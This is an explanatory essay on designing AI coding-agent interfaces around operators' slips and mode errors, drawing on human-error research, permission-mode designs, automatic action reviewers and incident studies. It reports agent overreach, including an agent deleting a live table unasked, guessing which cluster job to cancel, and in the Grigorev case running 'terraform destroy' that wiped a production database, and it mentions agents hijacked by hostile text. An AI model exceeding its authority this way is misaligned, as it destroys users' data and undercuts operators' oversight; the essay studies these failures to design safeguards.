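# Designing AI agent interfaces for predictable human slips and mode errors

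## Slips, mode errors and the operation of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Its operator is the person who instructs, configures or supervises it, or approves its actions. Operators sometimes name the wrong target, forget a step, approve a request without reading it, or act as if the agent were in a state it is not in. Psychologists were describing errors of this kind around 1980. The errors recur in patterns regular enough that a designer can plan for them.

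In a hypothetical case, an operator has two agent sessions open side by side, one working on a test copy of a company's database and the other on the live system. The operator wants to clear out the copy, types "delete the test data", and presses Enter in the wrong window. The live system happens to contain a table called test_accounts, which customers on trial subscriptions use every day. The agent deletes it, and the customers lose their accounts even though the operator had a sensible plan and worded it correctly.

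### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. Norman's later paper *Design rules based on analyses of human error* defines it in terms closer to the designer's concerns, as a case where the user's intention was proper but the results did not conform to it.

The psychologist James Reason classed slips as one kind of error in a scheme that Darby (2014) summarises in *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*. Reason defines an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that misses its goal for reasons other than chance. By this definition, a pedestrian hit by falling space debris has not made an error, and a golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree onto the green has not played well. A slip or lapse occurs when the plan was good but the actions departed from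 it, and a mistake occurs when the actions followed an inadequate plan. *Types of Error*, a De Montfort University teaching handout, repeats Reason's distinction between slips, which are failures of attention, and lapses, which are failures of memory, such as an omitted step, a lost place or a forgotten intention.

The opening case would be a mistake if the operator had believed that nobody used the live system's test_accounts table and had typed the instruction there on purpose. It would be a lapse if the operator had meant to take a backup first and forgotten. Reason thought mistakes much harder to detect than slips, because the right plan is often debatable, while a slip can be judged against the person's own intention. A safeguard that catches a slip serves that intention, so the operator has no reason to resist it.

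### Norman's three groups

Norman worked from roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from a personal collection and the rest from Reason's studies, accident reports and other published sources. Norman explains slips with a model of skilled action in which people store routines, called schemas. An intention activates a high-level routine, which activates the smaller routines beneath it, and each of those runs when conditions trigger it. A strongly activated routine can run even when the conditions match rather poorly. In Norman's example, a person drives to the fish store along a route almost identical to the drive home. The driver has to keep the deviation in mind, and if it is not active enough at the crucial turn, the driver follows the usual route and arrives home without fish. In this model, slips can arise while a person forms the intention, while the routines become active, or when something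 triggers them.

**Forming the intention.** A mode is a system state that changes what the same input does. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. The name comes from text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. Norman reports that in one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and then the ability to undo the damage. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in *Behind Human Error*, adds that a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the current configuration and a system that interprets input differently depending on that configuration.

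The plan mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a good example. In this mode, the agent researches and proposes changes before making them. Pressing Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode. But according to Anthropic's documentation, when a finished plan is on screen awaiting approval, the same keys approve the plan and the agent starts work. An operator who only wants to leave plan mode has to press Esc first.

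The other slip in this group is the description error, in which a person specifies an intended act too loosely and performs it on a similar but wrong object. For example, someone might put the lid of a sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size of opening. Similarly, an operator with folders called invoices-2025 and invoices-2026 can attach the wrong one to a task. The opening case arguably fits both categories, because the operator misjudged which session was receiving keyboard input and the two windows looked alike. Norman remarked that most slips have multiple causes.

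**Activating a routine.** In a capture error, a familiar habit replaces the intended action. Norman writes, "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." One person who had recently been playing cards counted photocopied pages up to ten, then continued with jack, queen, king. Similarly, an operator who has approved forty harmless test runs may decide to refuse the next request because it reaches the network, but press the approve key out of habit.

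Activation can also fade. Norman describes a person who forgets an intention but continues the actions it started, and ends up staring into the refrigerator with no idea why. Similarly, an operator might switch off an agent's approval requests for a tedious installation, intending to restore them afterwards, then take a phone call and start the next task without restoring them. Norman classes such loss-of-intention errors as slips, while Reason would call this one a lapse. Reason's separate term is useful because nothing appears on the screen to reveal a failure to act, and Norman observes that such failures are harder to detect than wrong acts.

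**Triggering slips** occur when the right routine runs at the wrong moment or not at all. An operator might press Enter too early, so that the agent receives "delete the old backups" without "except last week's". Or the operator might think "don't publish anything yet", never type it, and later feel sure of having done so. Norman's collection includes a case similar to the second, in which a person who had made a typing error thought of the character that deletes a line, carried on as if they had typed it, and got an error message.

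Norman deliberately gave no percentages because observers record slips selectively, and only something like continuous video would yield frequencies. Designers can use his classification to decide what kinds of slip to look for, but not to estimate how common each kind is.

It does help to explain why people miss their own slips. To detect a slip, a person needs feedback and has to compare it with their intention at the level where the error occurred. A van driver in Norman's collection wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window". The passenger was confused, and the driver repeated the request through several frustrating rounds. Norman suggests that the driver was checking whether the word came out properly, when the error was in the choice of word. An operator who rereads "delete the test data" before pressing Enter is making much the same check, and finds nothing wrong with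 the sentence. Awareness is not always enough to stop a slip either. *The Psychology of Slips* (Sellen and Norman, 1992) describes a person who planned to lock a door without the chain, then put the chain on while thinking throughout that this was not what they wanted.

### Why practice does not abolish slips

A natural response is to train operators better. That helps with some errors, and the reason it does not help with all of them lies in a framework by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, which Reason adopted. Rasmussen distinguished three levels of performance:

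- At the *skill-based* level, people run well-learned routines with little conscious control.
- At the *rule-based* level, they recognise a situation and apply a stored solution, such as a checklist.
- At the *knowledge-based* level, they have no stored solution and must reason one out.

Slips occur at the first level and mistakes at the other two. Reason's research began with a slip in the early 1970s. While Reason was making tea, a noisy cat demanded food, and Reason spooned cat food into the teapot. The teapot and the cat's bowl were both things to put food in. Both routines were habitual and the kitchen was familiar, so Reason was not watching the pot as someone making tea for the first time would have been.

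Practice moves work down the levels, towards skill-based performance. *EEG-Based Cognitive Control Behaviour Assessment*, a study with professional air traffic controllers, explains that people perform skill-based work without conscious attention and cannot describe how they control it or what information they rely on. The boundary between skill-based and rule-based work is blurred and depends on training and attention. Norman quotes Reason's observation that the more often and the more recently a sequence of actions has succeeded, the more likely it is to occur unintentionally. Lecture slides from George Mason University conclude that novices are more prone to mistakes and experts to slips.

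*What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, a qualitative study with nursing staff, describes a slip in which a nurse with more than five years' experience gave a patient co-codamol when the prescription said codeine. The patient had been on co-codamol since admission and had only just changed to codeine. The nurse, who was busy, saw the word codeine and gave the usual drug. A newly qualified nurse in the same study made a different kind of error because they were unsure how to spread "when required" doses over 24 hours. Sixteen of the errors that staff reported involved slips or lapses, and five involved mistakes. This ratio is suggestive at best, because it covers only errors that staff remembered and chose to talk about.

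Much of what an operator does with an agent (approving a request, switching modes, typing a five-word instruction) is short and repetitive, so it will quickly become skill-based. Training can teach an operator what a command does, but it cannot keep them attentive after hundreds of repetitions.

### How people operate an agent

Coding agents are the best-documented example, and operating other agents involves similar parts. The operator gives an *instruction*, usually in ordinary language. The operator or an administrator sets the *scope*, meaning the systems, data and actions that the agent can use for the task. A *permission mode* determines which actions need approval. *Approval* is the operator's yes or no to a particular request. *Supervision* is watching the work or reading the results afterwards. *Stopping* means interrupting the agent or letting an automatic limit stop it.

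Scope and permission mode are easy to confuse. According to OpenAI's documentation, its coding agent Codex has separate settings for the sandbox (the boundary within which commands run), for when the agent must ask, and for whether the user or a reviewing agent answers. Anthropic makes the same distinction in Claude Code, where the permission mode determines whether the agent asks and the sandbox limits what an action can reach once it runs. An operator can also save an allow-rule, which lets the agent take a whole class of actions without asking.

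Instructions can also set limits, but weaker ones. If an operator of Claude Code writes "don't push", the automatic checker treats that as a reason to block a push. But the checker finds the limit by rereading the conversation, and the message that stated it may be lost when a long conversation is condensed. Anthropic recommends a saved deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

Four kinds of permission mode cover most of the ground.

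| Kind | Examples | What happens before an action |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Manual (Claude Code); Default (Codex) | Claude Code asks before most edits, shell commands and network use. Codex works freely inside its sandbox and asks before leaving it. |
| Plan first | Plan (Claude Code) | The agent reads, explores and writes a plan. Edits normally wait until the operator approves the plan. |
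| Automatic check | Auto (Claude Code); Auto-review (Codex) | A second model reviews the riskier actions in the operator's place and blocks some of them. |
| No checks | Bypass permissions (Claude Code); Full Access (Codex) | Almost everything runs at once. In Claude Code, deny rules still hold. |

The case in the last row is not unusual. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode before the automatic check became the default.

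Claude Code's mode names can mislead users. Manual mode is called "default" in settings files, but interactive sessions in current versions start in auto mode. The "don't ask" mode blocks every action that would otherwise require asking the user, although its name sounds permissive. Plan mode does not block edits in terminal sessions where bypass permissions are available, so two sessions that both show "plan mode on" can behave differently.

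The default mode has also changed. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described a default in which the tool asked for approval before every file write and shell command. From August, new sessions on most subscription plans started in auto mode, and by November so did interactive terminal sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations under a health-privacy configuration. Claude Code shows a notice the first time. An operator who learned the tool in spring may still be relying, without quite realising it, on an approval prompt that no longer appears.

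### Four failures behind one deletion

The test_accounts table could have gone missing in at least four ways, and either "the agent deleted a live table" or "the user authorised it" in an incident report would fit all of them.

- **An operator's slip.** The operator meant the test copy and typed into the wrong session.
- **An operator's mistake.** The operator meant the live table, in the false belief that nobody used it.
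- **Habitual approval.** The agent proposed the deletion and asked. The operator pressed yes by routine, without judging the content.
- **Agent overreach.** The operator asked for a faster query. The agent decided that the table was in the way and removed it, which goes beyond anything the operator asked for or authorised.

Habitual approval is the odd one. It is not a slip in Norman's sense, because the operator intended to press the key and pressed it. Nor is it quite a mistake, since no belief about the table came into it. What is missing is the decision that the request existed to obtain. Both Anthropic and OpenAI treat this as an ordinary condition of manual review, and users approve nearly every request they see. (The forty-first approval above, by an operator who had resolved to refuse, is different. That one is a capture slip.)

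Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager and exceeds its authority, it makes an honest mistake, hostile text has hijacked it, or it pursues a goal of its own. The first is overreach. The second is closely related and corresponds to a human operator's mistake, as when an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test resource.

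To tell a slip, an overreach and a mistake apart, an investigator can compare what the operator wanted, what the operator entered, and what the agent did. In a slip, the operator entered something other than what they wanted. In an overreach, the agent did something other than what the operator entered. In a mistake, all three agree, but the operator was acting on a false belief. Logs record only what the operator entered and what the agent did, so a slip looks like an intended command and a habitual approval looks like consent. Only the operator can explain what they wanted, preferably soon afterward. Norman analyzed only slips that someone had written down immediately. Several failures can also occur together, as when an overreaching agent asks permission and the operator approves by reflex. Classifying the whole incident as "human error", a label with many critics, hides these distinctions.

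Two real cases are somewhat hard to classify using these distinctions. In the first, from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user told an agent "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job whose name was the closest match, and tried to delete it. The user's vagueness was probably not a description error if they meant to say those words. It would be a slip if the user had intended to type the job's number and left it out, and a mistake if they wrongly believed that only one job was running. Neither possibility explains why the agent guessed. Anthropic's rule treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, which makes this overreach. The rule seems right here, since the job might have belonged to somebody else and asking would have taken a few seconds. But the rule is a choice about who has to be precise, and someone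 who values an assistant that can infer what they mean would choose differently.

The second case is an allow-rule. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI let every command beginning with "python" run unreviewed. Anthropic regards such rules as practically equivalent to allowing every command, since a Python program can do almost anything. If a script then wipes a directory, the operator did not slip, because the rule does what the operator wrote. If the operator thought that "python" covered only harmless scripts, the rule was a mistake. If the operator saved it to stop the approval requests, it is closer to habitual approval, because the operator approved all later Python commands without examining them.

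A third possibility, which the four categories do not cover, is that the operator knew the danger and accepted it to save time. Reason called deliberate departures from safe procedure "violations", and thought them tempting because the benefits are immediate and the harm is remote. So the same line in a settings file can have three different causes. Better wording in the dialog would help with the first but do little for the third.

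### What delegation changes

A person who deletes files by hand issues each command and sees each result. With an agent, one sentence can start a long series of actions that the operator never typed. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. Under Auto-review, the reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the working agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked. The operator therefore had to consider only 3 of the 10,000 actions, and a slip in the original instruction could take effect at any of the other 9,997. OpenAI says the ratios depend on the task and the settings.

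The automatic reviewer may not catch the slip, because both companies' reviewers weigh an action against what the user asked for. This is sensible protection against overreach. Auto-review approves nominally risky actions if the user explicitly requested them. Anthropic's checker blocks the deletion of stored resources that the agent did not create, unless the user named the resource. In the opening case that rule might well save the table, because "the test data" does not name a specific resource. If the operator had typed "delete test_accounts" while meaning the copy, the command would have counted as authorisation, because a mistaken instruction looks more deliberate when it is precise.

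An agent may also hand part of a task to a second agent, known as a subagent, which receives the first agent's instruction in place of the user's message. Anthropic points out that every task then looks fully authorised, so its checker also reviews the task at handover. That review checks for work the user never requested, so it can miss an operator's slip, where the user did request the work but by mistake.

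A human assistant who received the instruction in the opening case might have asked, "On the live system?" Agents can ask too, but auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the prompt or a saved procedure explicitly relies on them. The operator's own senses also help less than they would in a kitchen. Norman found that people often catch a slip as the act begins, but they catch some slips only later. One person drank orange juice from a coffee mug and noticed when she wanted to pour coffee. The operator with two windows is in a similar position. The agent can finish the deletion in seconds while the test copy sits untouched in the other session, and the operator may first learn of the mistake from a customer's message.

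## Listing the slips an operator can make with an agent

Engineers in hazardous industries have long listed likely human errors before accidents happen. One widely used method is SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, which Embrey developed in 1986 for power stations, refineries and similar plants. An analyst breaks a job into steps, checks each step against a standard set of error types, and records the errors that could credibly happen. British sites under the major-accident regulations must analyse their critical tasks for human failures, and Henderson and Hunter, in *Developments in Human Factors Critical Task Reviews (HFCTR)*, trace most versions of this analysis back to SHERPA.

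Salmon, Stanton and Walker (2003), in *Human Factors Design Methods Review*, illustrate the method with a person programming a video recorder. Someone who forgets to switch the machine on notices at once because nothing works, but if they forget to check its clock, they may record the wrong hour, and no later step lets them correct the mistake. Only the second omission needs a redesign, such as a clock that sets itself.

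### The procedure

The analysis starts with a concrete job. In *THEA*, a method for anticipating operators' errors in cockpit designs, Fields, Harrison and Wright have the designer write out a scenario that covers the people, the setting, the tasks, the equipment and the ways events might turn out differently. They reason that people can picture how they would behave in a particular situation more easily than in general. For an agent, the scenario might be an engineer who clears out test data on a Friday afternoon while a second session deploys a fix. Past incidents and product changes, such as a new default permission mode, are good sources of scenarios.

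The designer then breaks the operator's part of the job into acts. With most agents these include choosing the session, naming the target, attaching files, stating limits, setting the mode, approving requests, interrupting, and handing the work to a colleague or a later session. The level of detail is a matter of judgement. Fields and colleagues suggest starting with broad goals and breaking them into individual actions only where that seems necessary. Setting the mode probably should be broken down this way, since a single key combination can do two different things.

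Five questions, adapted from SHERPA and THEA, cover most of the slips that Norman described:

- Could the operator do the right thing to the wrong object? A pilot who wants a speed of 190 knots can dial 190 with the heading knob, and the aircraft turns when it should slow down. This is a description error.
- Does a more frequent action resemble this one? If so, a capture error is possible.
- Does the same input do something else in another mode? If so, the operator can make a mode error.
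- Could the job seem finished with this step left out? A person can photocopy a document perfectly well and leave the copier card in the machine. This is a lapse.
- Could the operator act too early, too late or only halfway? These are triggering slips.

For each credible slip, the designer records four things. The *trigger* is the circumstance that makes the slip likely, such as two identical windows or a phone call. The *first wrong action* is the keystroke or omission itself, recorded exactly because the agent may do everything that follows. The *sign* is what would reveal the slip to the operator, and when it would appear. The *worst result* is what happens if the agent carries out the instruction competently and nobody notices in time.

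In SHERPA, the column closest to the sign of a slip is "recovery", where the analyst enters a later step at which the person could correct the error, or "None". This overstates the chance of recovery with an agent, which may have taken hundreds of actions before the operator's next step. A useful entry records whether the sign appears before or after the damage.

SHERPA analysts also rate each error's probability as low, medium or high. It makes sense to leave the probability column empty at first, because under SHERPA's rules an error that has never occurred is rated "low", and nearly every row for a new product would get that rating. Numerical slip rates need separate evidence.

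### Ten slips with one coding agent

Suppose an engineer at a small online shop uses a coding agent that can edit files, run commands and change the shop's cloud resources. The shop has a test system and a live one, the agent's permission modes work like those in Claude Code, and several sessions often run at once. A first list of slips might look like this.

| Act and slip | Trigger | First wrong action | Sign | Worst result |
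|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the session: description error | Two windows look alike | Types "delete the test data" in the live session | The database address in the agent's first command | Customers lose their accounts |
| Name the target: description error | Autocomplete offers last year's folder first | Accepts invoices-2025 | The folder name in the prompt | The agent overwrites closed accounts |
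| Name the target: capture error | The engineer deploys to the live system most days | Types "production" when meaning "staging" | The word in the prompt | Untested code takes the shop offline |
| Attach files: description error | A customer export sits beside a sample file | Attaches the export | File name and size beside the prompt | Customer data reach an outside service |
| State limits: lapse | A colleague interrupts | Sends the request without "don't publish yet" | A publishing step in the plan, if there is a plan | Unreleased prices go public |
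| Set the mode: mode error | A finished plan is awaiting approval | Presses Shift+Tab to leave plan mode, which approves the plan | The agent starts editing | An unread plan runs to the end |
| Set the mode: lapse | A phone call follows a tedious installation | Starts the next task with approvals still off | Only the mode label; no request appears | A destructive command runs at once |
| Approve: capture error | Forty harmless requests came first | Presses "yes" while meaning to refuse | The command, visible until the keypress | Secret keys leave the network |
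| Interrupt: description error | Two sessions are busy and one looks alarming | Stops the harmless one | Output continues in the other window | The deletion finishes |
| Hand over: lapse | The engineer changes computers | Leaves a needed file on the old one | An odd plan in the next session | The agent rebuilds or deletes live resources |

The rows that deserve attention first are those with a severe result and a late or weak sign. The forgotten approvals are one example, because the only clue is a label that the operator has stopped looking at. Fields and colleagues found a similar problem in a proposed cockpit. After a bird strike damaged two engines, the display would show the remaining actions for one engine but drop them when the crew turned to the other, so the crew could easily leave the first engine's actions unfinished.

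Habitual approval has no row because it is not a slip. A designer should still list it beside the capture error at approval, because the same request on the same screen fails in both cases.

How many slips such a list catches depends heavily on who makes it. Salmon and colleagues collected three tests of SHERPA that measured its validity (how well the predicted errors matched real ones) and its reliability (how consistent the predictions were). Two experts who analysed a ticket machine scored 0.8 for validity and 0.9 for reliability. Twenty-five novices scored 0.74 and 0.65 with a confectionery machine, but eight novices scored only 0.2 and 0.4 with a car radio-cassette player. All three devices had a fixed set of controls, whereas an agent accepts any sentence, so a list of slips for an agent will probably be less complete.

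Pooling several analysts' lists improves the predictions, and the analysis is quick enough to repeat. Learning SHERPA took about three hours, and the radio-cassette analysis took under three more. A shorter list of error types may also improve predictions. People who used the Human Error Template, a checklist of twelve error types for certifying flight decks, predicted pilots' errors more successfully than people who used SHERPA, although the template's developers ran that comparison.

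Salmon and colleagues also point out that the analysis limits which remedies designers consider. Going through the video recorder's buttons produces ideas for better buttons, but never for a recorder that needs no programming. Similarly, a designer who lists slips at the approval prompt will think of clearer prompts, but may not think to remove the agent's ability to delete the data.

### How Alexey Grigorev lost a database

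On the night of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of the course platform at DataTalks.Club, the online community he founded. The database held two and a half years of students' work. He had been using Claude Code to move another project's website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, is detailed enough to classify step by step.

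Terraform creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a written configuration, and it records the resources it manages in a state file. If the file is missing, Terraform plans as though none of those resources existed. The command "terraform destroy" deletes the resources listed in the file.

The trouble began when Grigorev decided to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month by putting the new website into the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. Claude advised keeping the two apart, but he overruled it. This was a mistake if he thought the danger was negligible. Since he had heard the warning, one could also call it a risk he accepted.

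Grigorev had also changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. In his post's timeline, he writes that he forgot it, which makes this a lapse. Further down, he writes that he had assumed the file was already in shared online storage, which makes it a mistake, because he would have seen no need to move it. A checklist for changing computers would help with the lapse but not the mistake, since someone who believed the file was already online would tick the box without checking.

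Without the file, Terraform planned to build everything again. Grigorev saw an implausibly long list of new resources and stopped the agent, but some duplicates already existed. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he adds that the plan contained about a hundred resources where he expected five or six. The agent was already carrying out the plan as he noticed this, because he had turned permission checks off. The agent therefore created the duplicates under a setting he had chosen. He would also have made a mode error if he had expected the agent to pause after the plan, but neither account makes clear whether he did.

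Grigorev then told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. According to the interview, he also told it to leave the live system alone and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the new resources with the old. He wrongly believed the deletions had finished, which makes this a mistake. A SHERPA analyst might enter it as "check omitted" or "operation mistimed", which describe his behaviour but not his belief.

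When the agent unpacked the archive, the old state file, which listed the whole live platform, replaced the new one, and Grigorev did not notice. This was an agent action, and whether it was also overreach is disputable. Comparing two files does not require replacing either, but he was bringing the old file across because Terraform needed it, and neither account quotes the exact request.

The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy", reasoning that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Because the old state file was in place, the command deleted the database, network, servers and load balancers. Running it would have been reasonable with the newer state file.

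The state file had in effect worked as a mode, because it changed what the same command did. The swap was an *indirect mode change*, one that the operator did not directly command, and letting the command run was a mode error. Grigorev considered the agent's argument and found it logical, so there is some reason to call his error a mistake rather than a slip. But treating the file as a mode is more useful to a designer, because it directs attention to the moment of the swap, when a warning could still have helped.

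The two accounts differ on whether Grigorev gave the last approval. In the post, the agent stated its intention and he "didn't stop" it. In the Rootly interview, he recalls thinking "Let's nuke it", and the accompanying summary refers to a command he approved. Later in the interview, he says, as in the post, that he saw the command and did not stop it. With permission checks off, the agent may never have made a formal request. The difference affects the remedy, because a clearer request can help someone who is about to approve a command, while someone who has to interrupt the agent needs enough time to do so.

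The command also deleted the automated snapshots, which Grigorev had counted on as backups. He had mistakenly believed that they would remain if the database was deleted, but this had done no harm until that evening. AWS support found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later. He has since set up independent backups and now runs Terraform commands himself.

An analyst who had listed the slips for this job in advance would probably have found the missing state file, because moving to a new computer is a kind of handover. The swap is harder to find because the operator did nothing when it happened, so a list of the operator's acts would not include it. The analyst can partly fill this gap by also asking, at each approval, what the agent could have changed since the operator last looked. Fields and colleagues similarly ask whether the user can perceive changes that the system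 makes on its own.

Some researchers would consider even the longer list too narrow. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of the field, concludes that analysts must move beyond individual errors to failures of whole systems. Grigorev's case supports that view. A file on the wrong computer could lead to the loss of his database only because two projects shared one setup, the agent ran unchecked, and the snapshots depended on the database. The "worst result" column can help a designer find such conditions if the designer also asks what makes each result possible.

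### Why incident collections contain few slips

Most incidents are documented in less detail than Grigorev's. The *Fortune* article *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) includes comments from Grigorev and attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but it doesn't mention the archive. Public incident databases rely largely on press reports like this one.

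*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two such databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. The researchers searched for the names of 98 agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for "agent" or "bot" in titles, and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then read the source reports and excluded 255 candidates. Of these, 135 did not concern a deployed agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm by the agent, and 68 involved harm that did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

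To develop their categories, two of the researchers described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. As a check, they then both coded the same 139 incidents. Their agreement on the categories ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They ended up with 12 "failure modes", where "mode" means a kind of failure. An incident can belong to several.

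| Failure mode | What went wrong | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Unclear provenance | Users could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it | 224 | 40 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
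| Unclear agent role | Users did not know that they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| Insufficient control | Users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | Users could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent moved away from its role or the user's wishes over time | 56 | 13 |
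| Unhealthy dependency | Users came to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks | 54 | 5 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permissions for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 28 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human failed | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Nobody could undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Limited visibility | Users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do | 38 | 19 |

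Wang and colleagues coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, where the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent led between points of human involvement. All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels.

These figures do not show that low-autonomy systems fail nearly twice as often, because the databases contain only published failures, not a count of all the tasks people gave to agents. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, with most of the high-autonomy cases in the later years, so the 453 partly reflect years when people mostly used chatbots and voice assistants. Severe harms, consumer products and English-language stories are probably overrepresented.

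The researchers also checked 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in all. But all 23 fit the existing failure modes, so the set of categories seems more reliable than the counts.

None of the 12 failure modes is an operator's slip. The researchers relied on observable evidence in the reports and avoided inferring what anyone intended. That is sensible for reliable coding, but it means slips can't be identified. If an operator means one folder but names another, a coder could easily record the resulting loss as a boundary violation by the agent.

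Better databases would help somewhat. Neither currently has a field for the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, or whether a checkpoint existed. Even then, many slips would go unreported, because people catch some before any harm occurs and few operators want to publicise the rest. A company's label for an incident is also open to dispute. Amazon blamed "user error" for an outage involving its Kiro agent, but Wang and colleagues classify it as overextended authority.

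Users' complaints are another possible source. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for descriptions of a "delegation failure". The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories. In a check against human labels, about 95% of the model's labels were correct, but it missed about a third of what the human readers found. The most common complaints were that an agent ran on without making progress (15.4%), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%) or departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan (11.5%).

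The differences between the two taxonomies reflect their sources. Running on without progress tops the Reddit list but has no counterpart among the 12 failure modes, presumably because an agent that wastes money overnight annoys its owner but doesn't make the news. Wang and colleagues include people who never used the agent, such as a gym member who lost a waitlist place when someone else's agent tested the booking system.

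The Reddit taxonomy excludes operator slips because it defines a delegation failure as conduct by the agent that departs from the user's expectations. One category includes agents that make changes while in plan mode. Mittal and colleagues list "mode error" among the terms they borrow from other fields, but in aviation the term refers to an error by the pilot. When a user complains that an agent edited files in plan mode, the agent may have disobeyed or the user may have accidentally approved the plan with Shift+Tab, and the post could be identical in both cases.

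The same researchers' survey of 73 experienced users is more directly useful for making a list. When asked for an example from memory, only 36 participants described a specific delegation failure, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. After reading short scenarios, participants recognised failures from their own experience in all 23 categories. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery had encountered it, although nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across the categories, neither unaided recall nor the number of Reddit complaints correlated with how many people had experienced a failure. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, so the figures for individual categories are rough.

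Asking operators which slips they make is therefore likely to produce a short, unrepresentative list. It is better to draft the rows from the operator's acts, turn each row into a short scenario, and ask operators whether it has happened to them. Participants also tended to expect more severe failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These are opinions rather than measurements of detection, but they are a reason to test the "sign" column with real operators, especially in the rows with the worst results.

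## Preventing mode errors

When an old state file replaced the new one in Grigorev's Terraform folder, it changed what the same command would do, although nobody had typed anything. An agent has many states that can change a command's effect in this way, but products usually call only one of them a mode. For example, at least five states can change what happens when an operator types "clear out the old files".

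| State | With one setting | With another |
|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | The agent asks before it deletes anything | The agent deletes at once |
| Connected account | The operator's own drive loses files | A drive that the whole company shares loses files |
| Environment | A test copy loses files that anyone can recreate | The live system loses customers' uploads |
| Working folder | The agent empties a folder of temporary files | The agent empties the project folder above it |
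| Remembered instructions | An earlier "only suggest" still holds, so the agent writes a list | The earlier message has dropped out of the conversation, so the agent deletes |

If each of the five states has only two settings, there are 32 possible combinations. If the screen shows only the permission mode, each of its two labels covers 16 of them. To find the states that matter in a particular product, a designer can take a common instruction and ask what, other than its wording, could change the result. The answers may include things people don't usually think of as settings, such as which account the browser is using.

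### What pilots knew about their automation

Airline pilots have supervised machines with many modes since the 1980s. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had 20 pilots fly a one-hour flight in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen already flew the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. During the flight, the researchers used tasks and questions to test whether the pilots knew what the automation was doing and what it would do next.

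One set of questions was about the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust. During take-off, a display shows "N1" while the autothrottle drives the thrust levers forward. Once the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the display shows "THR HOLD" and the pilot can position the levers by hand. Only 5 of the 20 pilots predicted both indications, 12 predicted one, and 3 predicted neither.

Sarter and Woods asked pilots how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull the thrust levers back, reverse the thrust and brake, but at that speed the autothrottle would push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnected it. Only four pilots disconnected it straight away, and one of them believed this was just the standard procedure. The researchers concluded that 65% of the pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaved during take-off. Another 15% could explain it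 afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it.

The pilots only had to describe the abandoned take-off, not fly it. Two of them said they would hold the levers back by hand "just in case", which might have worked. Still, these were professionals formally trained on a system whose modes a manual can list. Someone who started using a coding agent last month has had less training, and no manual can list everything the operator has told the agent to remember.

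In one part of the same flight scenario, the aircraft lost the radio signal that guides its descent. The matching symbols vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, yet some pilots took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods concluded that the absence of a cue is a poor way to signal trouble. An agent's operator faces the same problem with forgotten approvals.

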